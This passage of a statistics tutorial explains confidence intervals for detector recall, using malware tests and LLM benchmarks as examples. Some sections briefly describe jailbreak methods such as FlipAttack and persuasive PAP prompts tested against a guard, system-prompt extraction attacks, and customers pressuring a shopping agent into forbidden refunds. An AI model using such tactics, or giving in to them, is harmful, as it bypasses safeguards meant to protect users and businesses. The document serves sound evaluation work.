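Squaring both sides gives a quadratic equation in p, and its two solutions are the limits:

(x + z²/2)/(n + z²) ± z/(n + z²) × √(n p̂(1 − p̂) + z²/4)

The centre, instead of p̂, is now the recall we would measure after adding about four imaginary samples to the test, half of them detected. This pulls the centre strongly towards 50% when n is small, but the effect becomes negligible as n grows.

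The Agresti–Coull interval adds the same imaginary samples and then applies the Wald formula. With ñ = n + z² and p̃ = (x + z²/2)/ñ, it is

p̃ ± z × √(p̃(1 − p̃)/ñ)

At the 95% level, people often round this to "add two detections and two misses". Kahouadji (2025), in *A Comprehensive Comparison of the Wald, Wilson, and adjusted Wilson Confidence Intervals*, checked the rounding for every n from 1 to 1,000 and found that four extra observations work best for 95% intervals (z² ≈ 3.8), three for 90% (z² ≈ 2.7) and six for 99% (z² ≈ 6.6).

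The Clopper–Pearson interval assumes only that the binomial model is right, with no normal approximation. Its lower limit is the recall at which the probability of x or more detections is 2.5%, and its upper limit is the recall at which the probability of x or fewer is 2.5%. Statisticians call it exact because its coverage never falls below 95%, but the coverage is usually higher, so the interval tends to be wider than necessary.

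A Bayesian interval also uses the binomial model, but it needs a prior, which is a distribution that describes what we believed about p before the test. The convenient choice is a Beta(a, b) distribution, because the updated belief is then another Beta distribution:

Beta(a + x, b + n − x)

The 95% Bayesian interval runs from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile of the posterior distribution of the recall p. The parameters a and b of the beta prior act like imaginary detections and misses. Setting both to 1 makes every recall equally likely before the test, and setting both to ½ gives the Jeffreys prior, which puts more weight near 0% and 100%. If we accept the prior, there is a 95% probability that p lies in the interval. A confidence interval does not support that statement, but we can still compare the methods by how often their intervals contain the true recall over repeated tests.

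### Nine or ten detections out of ten

For a recall of 9 out of 10, the centre of the Wilson interval is (9 + 1.92)/13.84, or 78.9%. Its half-width is 1.96/13.84 × √(0.9 + 0.96), or 19.3 points. The interval therefore runs from 59.6% to 98.2%.

For a recall of 10 out of 10, the Wilson lower limit simplifies to n/(n + z²), which is 10/13.84, or 72.2%, and the upper limit is exactly 100%. Thulin gives the Clopper–Pearson lower limit in this case as 0.025^(1/n).

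| 95% interval | 9 of 10 detected | 10 of 10 detected |
|---|---|---|
| Wald | 71.4% to 108.6% | 100% to 100% |
| Wilson | 59.6% to 98.2% | 72.2% to 100% |
| Agresti–Coull | 57.4% to 100.4% | 67.9% to 104.3% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 55.5% to 99.7% | 69.2% to 100% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 58.7% to 97.7% | 71.5% to 99.8% |
| Bayesian, Jeffreys prior | 61.9% to 98.9% | 78.3% to 99.995% |

All the methods except Wald broadly agree. The Agresti–Coull limits can slightly exceed 100%, so analysts usually truncate them there. The Wald interval has worse problems. With nine detections in ten samples, its upper limit is an impossible 108.6%. With ten detections, it has zero width, which wrongly implies that ten samples are enough to establish that the detector never misses.

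Rullo's test of MalConv used ten samples per family. Each of its 34 perfect scores, on its own, is compatible with a true recall of 72%. The test does show that MalConv was bad at detecting Vflooder. It detected one sample in ten, which gives a Wilson interval of 1.8% to 40.4%.

The choice of formula matters less as n grows. For Anglin's 264 detections out of 300, the Wald interval is 84.3% to 91.7% and the Wilson interval is 83.8% to 91.2%, so each endpoint differs by half a point. With 30 positives and the same recall of 88%, the Wald interval is 76.3% to 99.6% and the Wilson interval is 71.9% to 95.5%. (88% of 30 is not a whole number, but this barely affects the comparison.) A reader who saw only the Wald interval would think the detector might be nearly perfect, and would rule out recalls of 72% to 76%, which are still consistent with the data.

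### Why the Wald interval fails near 0% and 100%

The Wald formula estimates the standard error from p̂, so the estimate is too small whenever p̂ is too close to 100%. The tests that overstate recall the most therefore have the narrowest intervals.

If true recall is 95% and the test has ten samples, the detector will catch all ten about 60% of the time. The Wald interval is then 100% to 100%, which excludes the true value, so a nominal 95% interval contains the true recall at most about 40% of the time. As true recall approaches 100%, the detector catches every sample more often, and coverage falls to zero for any fixed number of samples. By symmetry, the same happens as recall approaches 0%.

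A larger test does not reliably fix this. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, calculated the exact coverage of the Wald interval and found that it varies erratically with n. One of their examples corresponds to a detector that misses 0.5% of samples, for which coverage climbs slowly to 94.5% at 591 samples and then drops to 79.2% at 592.

The drop comes from tests with exactly one miss, which make up about 15% of tests. Their upper Wald limit on the miss rate is about 2.96/n, which is just above 0.5% with 591 samples and just below it with 592. At 592 samples, all of these intervals therefore stop containing the true rate. The coverage of any interval for a proportion has some jumps of this kind, because the number of detections has to be a whole number. Brown and colleagues identify this discreteness as the main source of error in the Wald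 interval's coverage, followed by the skew of the binomial distribution.

The Wald interval's coverage can also fall short at middling recalls. At a true recall of 50%, it is 95.1% with 17 samples but only 91.9% with 40. Many textbooks allow the interval if the expected numbers of successes and failures are both at least 5, or 10 in stricter versions. In the 40-sample case both are 20, which passes even the stricter rule. Nobody can check the rule, because the expected numbers depend on the unknown true recall. Brown and colleagues also proved that, in the limit of large n, worst-case coverage is at most 87.5% under the rule of 5 and at most 92.6% under the rule of 10.

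### Simulated coverage at high recall

Anglin simulated conditions common in classifier tests, with few positives and high recall. True recall was 50%, 60%, 70%, 80%, 90% or 95%, and the number of positives ranged from 10 to 250. For each combination, Anglin drew many random samples, computed 95% intervals by several methods, and counted how often each method's intervals contained the true recall.

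With a true recall of 95%, the Wald interval covered the true value 40.1% of the time with ten positives, in line with the calculation above, and 66% of the time with twenty. The Wilson interval's coverage was usually within 2.5 points of the intended 95%, and its worst was 89%, at 11 positives and a recall of 95%. Agresti–Coull coverage never fell below 92.5%, and Clopper–Pearson coverage was almost always above 95%.

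Anglin also tested the bootstrap, which many researchers use because it seems to avoid assumptions about the shape of the distribution. The basic version draws n results at random from the n observed ones, with replacement, so some can appear more than once and others not at all. It calculates recall on this resample, repeats this a few thousand times, and takes the middle 95% of the recalls as the interval. This percentile bootstrap performed as badly as the Wald interval, with coverage of 38.1% for ten positives and 66% for twenty.

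When the detector has caught all ten samples, every bootstrap resample consists of ten detections, so every resampled recall is 100% and the interval has no width. More resamples do not help, since none of them can contain a miss that was not in the original test. When the percentile bootstrap failed in Anglin's simulations, it was usually because the lower limit was above the true recall, so its errors mostly overstate the detector's recall.

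The bias-corrected and accelerated bootstrap adjusts which percentiles form the interval. This improved coverage but was still unreliable with fewer than about 50 positives at 90% recall and fewer than about 75 at 95% recall.

Anglin's simpler repair adds one imaginary detection and one imaginary miss to the data before resampling. For 10 detections out of 10, each resample then draws twelve results from eleven detections and one miss, and the interval runs from 75% to 100%. In the simulations, coverage was about 95% or higher for nearly all combinations. Adding two of each overcorrected in small samples, because the upper limit tended to fall below a high true recall.

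There is little reason to bootstrap recall alone, since the Wilson formula is quicker and works well. Correcting the bootstrap is more useful for the F1 score, which has no simple binomial formula. Anglin simulated data in which 10% of texts were positive. With 30 to 100 texts, the ordinary bootstrap rarely reached 90% coverage for F1. Adding one imaginary case to each of the four counts (true and false positives, true and false negatives) brought coverage close to 95% in almost all conditions.

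### Small tests of language models

The same problem has become common in language-model benchmarks, many of which have shrunk as tasks have become harder and more expensive to write. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) give the example of FrontierMath, a set of about 300 research-level mathematics problems in 23 categories, some with fewer than three problems. They argue that each category needs its own interval because problems from different categories do not come from one distribution. By the same argument, a tester with a few samples from each of many malware families needs a separate interval for each family.

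The central limit theorem (CLT) justifies the normal approximation behind the Wald interval. "Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals With Fewer Than a Few Hundred Datapoints" reports Wald intervals that had zero width or extended past 100% in two real tests, one with 20 questions and one with 15.

The main simulation used 100 true accuracies drawn evenly between 0% and 100%, with 200 datasets for each accuracy at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions). This produced 80,000 datasets, and the simulation was repeated five times. Wald and bootstrap intervals fell short of their nominal coverage, especially in the smaller datasets. Even with 100 questions, the 95% Wald interval contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. Wilson intervals and Bayesian intervals with a uniform prior did well at every size, while Clopper–Pearson intervals were wider than necessary.

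The Bayesian intervals in this simulation were mathematically guaranteed to have correct average coverage, because the true accuracies were drawn from the same uniform distribution used as the prior. Bowyer and colleagues therefore also ran simulations in which the two did not match, including some with the true accuracy fixed at 50%, 80% or 95%. The mismatch made some Bayesian intervals too wide in small samples, but this excess width shrank quickly with more data, and the Bayesian intervals generally did at least as well as Wald intervals.

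Bowyer and colleagues recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals for a single model on independent questions. Wald-type and bootstrap intervals also had poor coverage in small samples when they simulated related groups of questions, comparisons between two models, and F1 scores. For these cases they recommend Bayesian methods with a model that matches the structure of the data, partly because few ready-made alternatives exist. They deliberately give no sample size above which the Wald interval becomes safe. The better methods require almost no computation and do no worse on large samples, so there is little reason to look for such a threshold.

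### Choosing between the intervals

Anglin prefers Agresti–Coull for its simplicity and high coverage, and regards Wilson and Clopper–Pearson as reasonable alternatives. Brown and colleagues recommend Wilson or Jeffreys for up to 40 samples and Agresti–Coull above that, where the three are very similar. Thulin says some regulators insist on exact intervals. They disagree mainly about whether a 95% interval should contain the true value 95% of the time on average or at least 95% of the time in every case.

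Thulin calculated that a Clopper–Pearson interval, which meets the stricter standard, is on average about 1/n wider than a Wilson, Jeffreys or Agresti–Coull interval, whatever the true proportion. The difference is one percentage point for a family with 100 samples and a third of a point for one with 300.

The Clopper–Pearson interval may be worth its extra width for very good detectors. Anglin's simulations stop at a recall of 95%, and the Wilson interval can do worse above that. Suppose true recall is 98.3% and the test has ten samples. If the detector catches nine, the Wilson interval's upper limit is 98.2%, just below the true recall. The interval therefore contains the true recall only when the detector catches all ten, which happens 84% of the time. The Clopper–Pearson interval for nine detections extends to 99.7%, and its coverage at this recall is about 99%.

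The problem is more extreme for the Bayesian interval with a uniform prior. After ten detections out of ten, its upper limit is 99.8%, so if true recall is 99.9%, no result of the test gives an interval that contains it. The usual remedy is to set the upper limit to 100% whenever the detector detects every sample. Brown and colleagues likewise describe modified Wilson and Jeffreys intervals that remove the worst drops in coverage near 0% and 100%.

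For most families, any of these intervals is good enough. A report should name the interval it uses and give x and n so that readers can calculate a different one.

### When no attack gets through

In *MEMBRANE*, Choi, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested a guard that screens requests before they reach a language model. They rewrote harmful requests from HarmBench, a public collection, using six jailbreak methods, which disguise a request so that a model will comply with it. Each method had 320 test prompts, and the guard blocked all 320 for FlipAttack, which scrambles the characters in the text.

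The results table lists a 0.0% attack success rate for FlipAttack, which is a measured recall of 100%. At 100% measured recall, the Wilson upper limit on the share of prompts that get past the guard is z²/(n + z²), which here is 3.84/323.84, or 1.2%. True recall on FlipAttack prompts could therefore be as low as 98.8%. At that recall, about 12 of every 1,000 new FlipAttack prompts would get past the guard.

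On AgentHarm, a collection of harmful tasks for models that use software tools, there were only 176 attacks per method, so the confidence interval for the share of attacks admitted has an upper limit of 2.1% even for a guard that admits none. TrustAgent, a rival guard, stopped all 176 FlipAttack tasks but also refused 80.7% of the benign tasks.

If the only question is how bad the guard could be, a one-sided limit is more natural. The one-sided 95% Clopper–Pearson limit on the miss rate is the value m for which a result of no misses would have a probability of 5%:

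(1 − m)^n = 0.05

For 320 prompts, m is 0.93%. Except in very small samples, m is close to 3/n, so finding no misses in 100 prompts is consistent with a miss rate of up to about 3%, and finding none in 1,000 is consistent with a rate of up to about 0.3%.

The approximation is inaccurate for very small families, where an observed recall of zero is even less informative. If a detector catches none of three samples, the Wilson interval for its recall runs from 0% to 56%. Some of the seven Android families that *VOLTRON* missed completely may be this small.

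Choi and colleagues ran their system with three random seeds, and no FlipAttack prompt from HarmBench got through in any run. All three runs used the same 320 prompts, so the researchers did not pool them as zero out of 960, which would have lowered the upper limit from 1.2% to 0.4%. Repeating the test shows whether the system's answers are stable, but it adds no new samples of the attack.

### Variation outside the interval

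The interval from 98.8% to 100% applies to one system and one kind of attack, and it accounts only for the random draw of the 320 prompts. Retraining the system can also change the result. Choi and colleagues report the variation between seeds separately, for a score that combines the share of attacks stopped with the share of benign requests let through. On AgentHarm, the standard deviation of this score across three runs was between 0.8 and 3.5 points, depending on the attack.

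Another split would change both the test prompts and the examples the guard learns from, but the interval accounts only for the change in test prompts. Before the test, the researchers fill the guard's memory with examples of past attacks. In a separate experiment, they left out FlipAttack and used fewer examples of the other five attacks. With its memory frozen, the guard let through 15.0% of FlipAttack prompts, more than ten times the interval's upper limit of 1.2%. The smaller memory may account for part of the increase.

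The interval also doesn't apply to other families. In the main test, for example, the same guard let through 22.3% of prompts from PAP, a method that adds persuasive arguments to harmful requests.

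## Intervals when the samples come from few families

An interval for recall on new families has to allow for the chance that other families would have been easier or harder to detect. Testing more samples from the same families barely reduces this uncertainty. If a detector catches 99 of 100 files from one ransomware family, it probably relies on something most of the family's files share, so testing another 1,900 files from that family would mostly confirm the result and provide almost no evidence about a family that someone else wrote.

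The earlier invented test had ten families of 2,000 samples, a mean recall of 70% and a standard deviation of 30 points between the families' true recalls. Here it is applied to one finished model, so training adds no variation. If all 20,000 samples were independent, the standard error would be √(0.7 × 0.3 / 20,000), or 0.32 points, and a 95% interval would extend about 0.6 points either way.

If the ten families are the independent units, the standard error is 30/√10, or 9.5 points. In practice the 30-point standard deviation would be an estimate from only ten families, so the multiplier comes from the t distribution with nine degrees of freedom. That distribution has heavier tails than the normal distribution, which raises the multiplier from 1.96 to 2.26. The interval extends about 21 points either way, from roughly 49% to 91%.

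The narrow interval is about right for a claim about these ten families, though slightly too wide because the test fixes how many samples come from each family. The correct half-width for that claim is about 0.5 points. For a claim about new families, the interval is too narrow by a factor of more than thirty.

### Effective sample size

The intraclass correlation, ρ, is the share of the total variance that comes from differences between families:

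ρ = σ_B² / (σ_B² + σ_W²)

Here σ_B² is the variance of true recall between families, and σ_W² is the average of r(1 − r), the variance of single detections within a family. The value of ρ is 0 when every family has the same recall, and 1 when the detector detects every sample in some families and none in the others. In the invented test, σ_B² is 0.09 and σ_W² is 0.12, so ρ is 0.09/0.21, or 0.43.

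ρ is also the correlation between the outcomes of two samples from the same family. With B samples per family, each outcome is correlated with B − 1 others, which multiplies the variance of the average by

design effect = 1 + ρ(B − 1)

The effective sample size is the total number of samples divided by the design effect. In the invented test, the design effect is 1 + 0.43 × 1,999, or about 860, so the 20,000 samples provide as much information about new families as roughly 23 independent samples would.

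| Samples per family | Total samples | Design effect | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| 10 | 100 | 4.9 | 20.6 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 43 | 23.0 |
| 2,000 | 20,000 | 858 | 23.3 |

As the number of samples per family, B, grows, the effective sample size approaches G/ρ, where G is the number of families. Here that limit is 23.3, and ten samples per family already give most of it.

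A small ρ can still matter when families are large. With ρ = 0.01 and 2,000 samples per family, the design effect is 21, and the 20,000 samples give about as much information as 950 independent ones. MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb (2022), in *Cluster-Robust Inference*, a guide for economists, warn that the error from ignoring such groups, which economists call clusters, grows with cluster size even when the correlations within clusters are tiny.

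The formula assumes families of equal size. Anglin notes that the average size is a reasonable substitute for B when sizes differ, but this fails for very uneven malware collections. Suppose one family has 9,100 samples and nine others have 100 each. The average size is 1,000, which with ρ = 0.43 would again give an effective sample size of about 23. But the largest family almost entirely determines the pooled recall. If B is instead the sum of the squared family sizes divided by the total number of samples, which is 8,290 here, the effective sample size is about 3. An average that gives each family equal weight avoids the loss caused by uneven sizes, but it estimates a different quantity.

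Language-model benchmarks have the same structure. In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) repeatedly drew 100 problems from GSM-Symbolic and computed one model's score on them. GSM-Symbolic is a set of school mathematics problems in which each template produces many variants with different names and numbers. The score's standard deviation between draws was 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 templates, and 9.2 points when they came from ten templates with ten variants each. An ordinary interval was 13 to 14 points wide in both cases, so its coverage fell from 99% with 100 templates to 51% with ten.

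More data from the same groups can increase the rate of false discoveries. Saravanan, Berman and Sober (2020), in *Application of the hierarchical bootstrap to multi-level data in neuroscience*, simulated recordings of many neurons in each of 1,000 animals and split the animals at random into two groups with no true difference. A t-test that treated every neuron as independent found a significant difference 46% of the time with ten neurons per animal and almost 96% of the time with 3,000. The extra neurons shrank the calculated standard error, but the real error stayed about the same because it came from differences between animals.

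### Three ways to compute the interval

Anglin describes an adjustment to the Wilson and Agresti–Coull intervals that needs no resampling:

1. Compute the pooled recall p̂ and estimate ρ from how much recall varies between families, after subtracting the variation that finite samples would cause anyway.
2. Divide the total number of samples by the design effect to get the effective sample size.
3. Multiply that by (1.96/t)², where t is the 95% multiplier from the t distribution with G − 1 degrees of freedom.
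4. Use the result as n in the Wilson or Agresti–Coull formula, with p̂ unchanged.

The third step accounts for estimating the variation from only G families. In the invented test, it reduces the effective sample size from 23.3 to 17.5, which gives a Wilson interval of 46.6% to 86.2%. This is close to the simple t interval on the ten family recalls, but a Wilson interval can never extend below 0% or above 100%.

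The cluster bootstrap resamples whole families:

1. Draw G families at random from the G in the test, with replacement, so that some appear twice or more and others not at all.
2. Keep all the samples of each family drawn.
3. Compute recall on the resulting dataset, with the same weighting as the original estimate.
4. Repeat a few thousand times and take the middle 95% of the recalls as the interval.

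The hierarchical bootstrap changes the second step by drawing samples with replacement from each selected family, as many as the family originally had. The results then vary with both the choice of families and the choice of samples within them.

Resampling individual files from the pooled data would miss the variation between families, since every resample would contain nearly the same mix of them. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), a study of how language models acquire harmful behaviour, therefore resamples only clusters. For some results, it had kept only the overall rate across 670 generated answers, which made a cluster bootstrap impossible, so it used a Wilson interval with n set to 52, the number of prompts. This interval is about three and a half times as wide as it would be with n = 670. The choice is cautious because it is equivalent to assuming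 that all the answers to one prompt succeed or fail together.

### Coverage with few families

Anglin tested these methods on a simulated population of 2,000 people with 60 texts each. The classifier's accuracy varied from person to person with a mean of 90% and a standard deviation of 10 points, which gives a ρ of about 0.11. Each sample contained between 5 and 50 people, with an average of either 3 or 30 texts each, and Anglin drew 1,000 samples for each number of people.

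With about 30 texts per person, the ordinary Agresti–Coull interval contained the true value only about 65% of the time. For 20 people, the other methods did much better:

| 95% interval, 20 people with about 30 texts each | Coverage |
|---|---|
| Agresti–Coull, effective sample size | 93.0% |
| Agresti–Coull, effective sample size and degrees of freedom | 94.7% |
| Cluster bootstrap with an imaginary person | 91.7% |
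| Hierarchical bootstrap with an imaginary person | 94.7% |

The imaginary person has one correct and one incorrect classification, like the imaginary samples in Anglin's fix for the ordinary bootstrap. Without the imaginary person, the cluster bootstrap's coverage never reached 95% in the 30-text case and was below 90% with fewer than 20 people. With about three texts per person, adding the imaginary person gave both the cluster and hierarchical bootstraps roughly the right coverage, though the hierarchical bootstrap's intervals were a little too wide.

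The plain cluster bootstrap gives intervals that are too narrow when there are few families. Its standard error is too small by a factor of √((G − 1)/G), where G is the number of families, as *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap* (2014) explains. Taking the middle 95% of the resampled recalls also roughly amounts to using a multiplier of 1.96, when few families call for the larger t multiplier. With ten families, these two errors shrink the half-width from 21 points to about 18. Even if family recalls were normally distributed, coverage would be about 90% with ten families and about 85% with five, instead of 95%.

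The third reason is that family recalls are usually far from normally distributed. Suppose a detector catches 95% of families completely and misses the other 5% entirely. A test of ten families will include none of the missed families 60% of the time. Every resample then has perfect recall, and the interval has zero width. The t interval on family recalls also has zero width, because the families in the test all have the same recall.

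On GSM-Symbolic, Qiu found that coverage of the cluster bootstrap fell from 97% with 50 templates to 93% with 20 and 85% with 10. Qiu also drew 40 tasks at a time from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 programming tasks from 12 software repositories. Coverage there fell from 91% with eight repositories to 53% with two. With one repository it was zero, because every resample is the same.

More clusters do not guarantee good coverage either. *Asymptotic results under multiway clustering* (2018) cites a common rule of thumb that reliable intervals need 30 to 50 clusters. In a simulation with 40 clusters, *Selection-Aware Stress Testing for Interactive Agents* (2026) found that intervals from a related bootstrap contained all the true values in a set 90.6% to 93.5% of the time, below the 95% target. A more conservative method based on the t distribution did so at least 96.4% of the time.

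#### Why the hierarchical bootstrap did better

The hierarchical bootstrap's good result in Anglin's simulation depends on the size of the groups. The measured recall of a family already includes sampling error, so resampling whole families captures both sources of variation. Resampling within families then counts the sampling error a second time. Ignoring the small-G correction, the variances are roughly:

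cluster bootstrap: (σ_B² + σ_W²/B) / G

hierarchical bootstrap: (σ_B² + 2σ_W²/B) / G

The first expression is the correct variance. If the families do not differ, σ_B² is zero and the second expression is twice the first, which makes the standard error √2 (about 1.4) times too large. Saravanan and colleagues found this factor when they simulated independent neurons, and their false positive rate was 0.66% instead of the intended 5%.

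With 30 texts per person, the double counting widens Anglin's intervals by about 10%, which happens to offset most of the shortfall from having few people, but it barely widens an interval when there are 2,000 samples per family. Both bootstraps would therefore give the same overly narrow interval for a malware test with ten large families, so the adjustment for degrees of freedom is the better choice.

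Another option is to estimate the between-family variance from data outside the test. Qiu estimated ρ from either problems based on other questions or the published results of other systems, then widened the ordinary interval by a factor of the square root of the design effect. Coverage on tests concentrated in few sources rose to between 93% and 98%, even for SWE-bench tests with a single repository. However, coverage was as low as 76% for a score that gives credit if any of 16 attempts succeeds. The method also assumes the borrowed ρ is right for the new system, but ρ mostly ranged from 0.007 to 0.073 across 129 SWE-bench submissions. For malware, Patel and colleagues' matrix of recalls on 184 families could supply an estimate, but only for detectors trained in a similar way.

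### Seventeen families of attacks on a shopping assistant

The two kinds of interval differ greatly in *TACT-Bench* (Hashemi Rad, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of AI agents that handle orders and refunds for an online shop. A simulated customer tries to talk the agent into something the shop's policy forbids, such as sending a refund to a new gift card at an outside email address. The customer changes tactics as the agent resists and eventually accepts a permitted alternative if there is one.

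Their main metric is the attack-induced failure rate (AFR), the share of these conversations that fail. A conversation fails if the assistant uses a tool that the task forbids, or if the shop's database does not end up in the state that the correct actions would have produced. An assistant therefore fails if it resists the attack but also refuses the permitted alternative. The AFR averaged 39.3% over six assistants, and such refusals or other incomplete resolutions accounted for 22 of those percentage points. One minus the AFR is the proportion of attacks handled correctly, so the methods for recall apply to it directly.

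The 153 attacks in the basic test come from 17 scenarios that the researchers wrote by hand. Each scenario has an original version and eight copies with different names, accounts and order numbers. A Wilson interval that treats the 153 attacks as independent has a half-width of 7 to 8 points for a single assistant. When Hashemi Rad and colleagues resampled the 17 scenario families instead, the half-width was about 18 points.

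This implies a design effect of nearly 6 and a ρ of about 0.6, so the 153 attacks are equivalent to about 27 independent ones. The ρ is this high because the AFR varied widely between scenarios. Averaged over the six assistants, it was zero for requests to change who may pick up an order and 92.6% for requests to change an account's recovery contact. If an attack succeeds against an assistant, the same story with a different customer's name will probably succeed too.

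The wider intervals affect the paper's conclusion about the strongest earlier method, which works up to the forbidden request through smaller ones. The new attacks raised the average AFR by 14.1 points over that method, but the family-level interval for this increase runs from −0.2 to 29.2 points, so it just includes zero. The intervals for the increases over the other three methods exclude zero.

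Hashemi Rad and colleagues used a million resamples, which removes almost all the resampling noise, but their samples still come from only 17 scenario families. Their intervals are still a little too narrow for the reasons above. Correcting the standard error and using the t multiplier for 17 families would raise the 18 points to about 20.

### Four families and one miss in a thousand

AdvGuard, which detects attempts to extract a chatbot's hidden instructions, is a harder case. In *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks*, its recall was at least 99.9% on each of the four withheld attack families. The four recalls have a standard deviation of 0.05 percentage points, so a t interval for their average extends less than 0.1 points either way. Anglin's adjustment gives a lower limit of about 99.7%, assuming about 1,000 attacks per family and a ρ of zero.

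All of these calculations use the variation among the four tested families to estimate the variation among unseen ones. But the four could well all be easy ones. Suppose we count each family as a single success or failure, depending on whether the detector can handle it. If the four were random draws from all such families, four successes out of four would give a Wilson interval of 51% to 100%. The detector could therefore miss about half of all new families and still produce this result reasonably often. The one-sided exact limit is similar, with failure on up to 53% of families.

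Better formulas for small numbers of clusters do not fully solve this. *Estimating relative risks in multicenter studies with a small number of centers* found that, in simulated medical studies with four centres, a standard method for clustered data had 85% to 87% coverage, and a small-sample correction generally restored it. However, the outcome rate in the simulated control groups was 15%, far enough from zero for the data to show some variation. *Sample size determination for external pilot cluster randomised trials*, a tutorial for medical researchers, uses the t distribution for small numbers of clusters but cautions that its approximations break down for proportions close to 0 or 1.

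The choice between 99.7% and 51% as the lower limit depends on how likely a new attack is to resemble the old ones. AdvGuard checks for direct requests to reveal the instructions and for a series of similar questions in one session. An attack that repeatedly rephrases its request should trigger the second check even if its wording is new, so near-perfect recall on another such attack would be unsurprising. An attack that spreads its questions over several accounts would not leave such a series in any one session, but the paper explicitly excludes this attack from the threats considered.

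In a separate test, the researchers mixed attack queries with ordinary ones from five sources. Recall on one of the four known families, the attack of Zhang and colleagues, ranged from 91.1% to 100% depending on the source. This range is much larger than the 0.1-point range between withheld families, and no interval based on the four family recalls accounts for it.

### Whether the families are a random sample

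The calculation for AdvGuard assumed that the four attacks were random draws, but the researchers chose four leading attacks that fit their threat model. The 17 scenarios in *TACT-Bench* came from its authors. Xu, Zafar and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Detection*, likewise built 300 conversations about housing scams from 20 scenario families, each in 15 versions. In Anglin's simulation, by contrast, a computer drew the people at random from a known population, and the good coverage of the adjusted intervals depends on that.

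Random sampling is rare even for individual test questions. Bean, Kearns and colleagues reviewed 445 language model benchmarks in *Measuring what Matters* (2025) and found that 17.1% used some random sampling, including 7.0% that used only random sampling. Another 12.3% used only data that were easily available. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) asks researchers to justify how they selected benchmark problems and, if the selection was not random, to discuss what this means for generalising the results.

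A family-level interval for hand-written scenarios shows roughly how much the result might change if the same people wrote another 17 scenarios in the same way. It does not account for real attackers, who may have different ideas. It usually reflects the uncertainty better than an interval that treats 153 near-copies as independent, but the selection of families can make it wrong in either direction.

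The choice of families can bias average recall. Well-known malware families are probably easier to detect than obscure ones, because there are more samples and analyses of them, so a test of well-known families will tend to overstate recall on the rest. A benchmark that collects the attacks most likely to succeed will tend to understate it. The choice of families can also affect the width of the interval. Researchers who deliberately cover very different kinds of attack may get more variation between families than exists in practice, which would make the interval too wide. A test made up of variations on one idea would make it too narrow.

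Families may also depend on one another. Malware authors copy code, so a detector that recognises one family may recognise its relatives for the same reason. MacKinnon and colleagues stress that methods for clustered data allow any dependence within clusters but assume independence between them. If ten families come from three code bases, treating the code bases as the units is safer, even though the interval will be very wide with only three.

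Recall estimates are less uncertain when the test includes most of the families of interest. If a test includes a random G of the N families in a closed archive, the between-family contribution to the variance of the estimate is multiplied by 1 − G/N. With ten of twelve families and a between-family standard deviation of 30 points, this correction reduces the standard error from 9.5 points to 3.9. Qiu found it essential for SWE-bench, where tests often included a large share of the available repositories and omitting the correction overstated the increase in standard deviation by 25% to 35%. The correction has almost no effect when a test includes 16 of 533 ransomware families, and it does not apply to families that do not exist yet.

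Families do not always create a design effect. When Anglin drew 1,200 texts directly from the whole population, instead of choosing people first, ordinary intervals had about 95% coverage. A company that draws 1,200 files at random from all the malicious files its customers encountered last month can use an ordinary Wilson interval for recall on that month's malware, however many families there were, because each file is an independent draw from that month's mix. Next month's mix may include new families, and the company's evidence about recall on those is limited by the number of families it has sampled.

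If a collection has hundreds of labelled families, researchers could draw the test families at random from the full list, instead of taking the largest or most famous, and train on the rest. The family-level interval would then be valid for the whole collection, including its small and obscure families. To learn about families not yet collected, researchers could also hold back families that first appeared after a certain date and check whether recall on them falls within the interval computed from older families.

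## Repeated splits of the same data

Researchers who cannot collect more malware can split the files they have repeatedly. For each random split, they train the detector and measure its recall. After twenty or a hundred rounds, they report the average, which is usually a better estimate than any single score. Many also divide the standard deviation of the scores by the square root of the number of scores and call the result a standard error. That figure is usually too small, often by a lot, because all the scores come from the same files.

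Suppose a dataset has 1,000 malicious files, the detector's true recall is 80%, and each split puts 200 of them in the test set. Suppose that retraining barely changes which files the detector misses. The recall measured on one split then has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 200), or 2.8 points. A hundred independent tests of this size would reduce it to 0.28 points but would need 20,000 files. Testing each of the 1,000 files once gives a standard error of 1.3 points, and further splits of the same files cannot reduce it.

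### Why the scores move together

Two random test sets of 200 files share 40 files on average. If those 40 happen to be easy, both scores come out high. The two training sets share about 640 of their 800 files, so a gap in the training data tends to hurt both models. Most files in one test set are also in the other split's training set, which links the scores less obviously.

Let σ² be the variance of one split's score if someone repeated the whole experiment with a new dataset, and let τ be the covariance between the scores of two splits. The variance of a sum of K scores contains K variances and K(K − 1) covariances, one for each ordered pair:

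Var(sum) = Kσ² + K(K − 1)τ

Dividing by K² gives the variance of the average:

Var(average) = σ²/K + (K − 1)τ/K

As K grows, the first term goes to zero and the second approaches τ. More splits remove the noise from how the files were divided, but not the noise from having only these 1,000 files.

The covariance τ between scores cannot be estimated from their standard deviation. Anything that raises or lowers all the scores together leaves the differences between them unchanged, so their sample variance S² has an expected value of σ² − τ, where σ² is the variance of a single score. The true variance of the mean over K splits is τ + (σ² − τ)/K, but the usual estimate, S²/K, has an expected value of (σ² − τ)/K. It is therefore too low by τ on average, however many splits there are.

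In the example, σ² is 8 squared points and τ is about 1.6. With 100 splits, the true standard error is 1.3 points, but the usual formula gives 0.25. A nominal 95% interval based on the smaller figure would contain the true recall only about 30% of the time.

*Model validation in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026), a tutorial for biomedical researchers, warns that the standard deviation of fold scores describes the differences among the folds and does not automatically give an uncertainty interval. How much this matters depends on the splitting scheme. In K-fold cross-validation, the analyst divides the data into K equal parts and tests on each part once after training on the others. No file is in two test sets, so the main source of τ in the example disappears. The rest of τ comes from the shared training data and can be small or large depending on the learning method.

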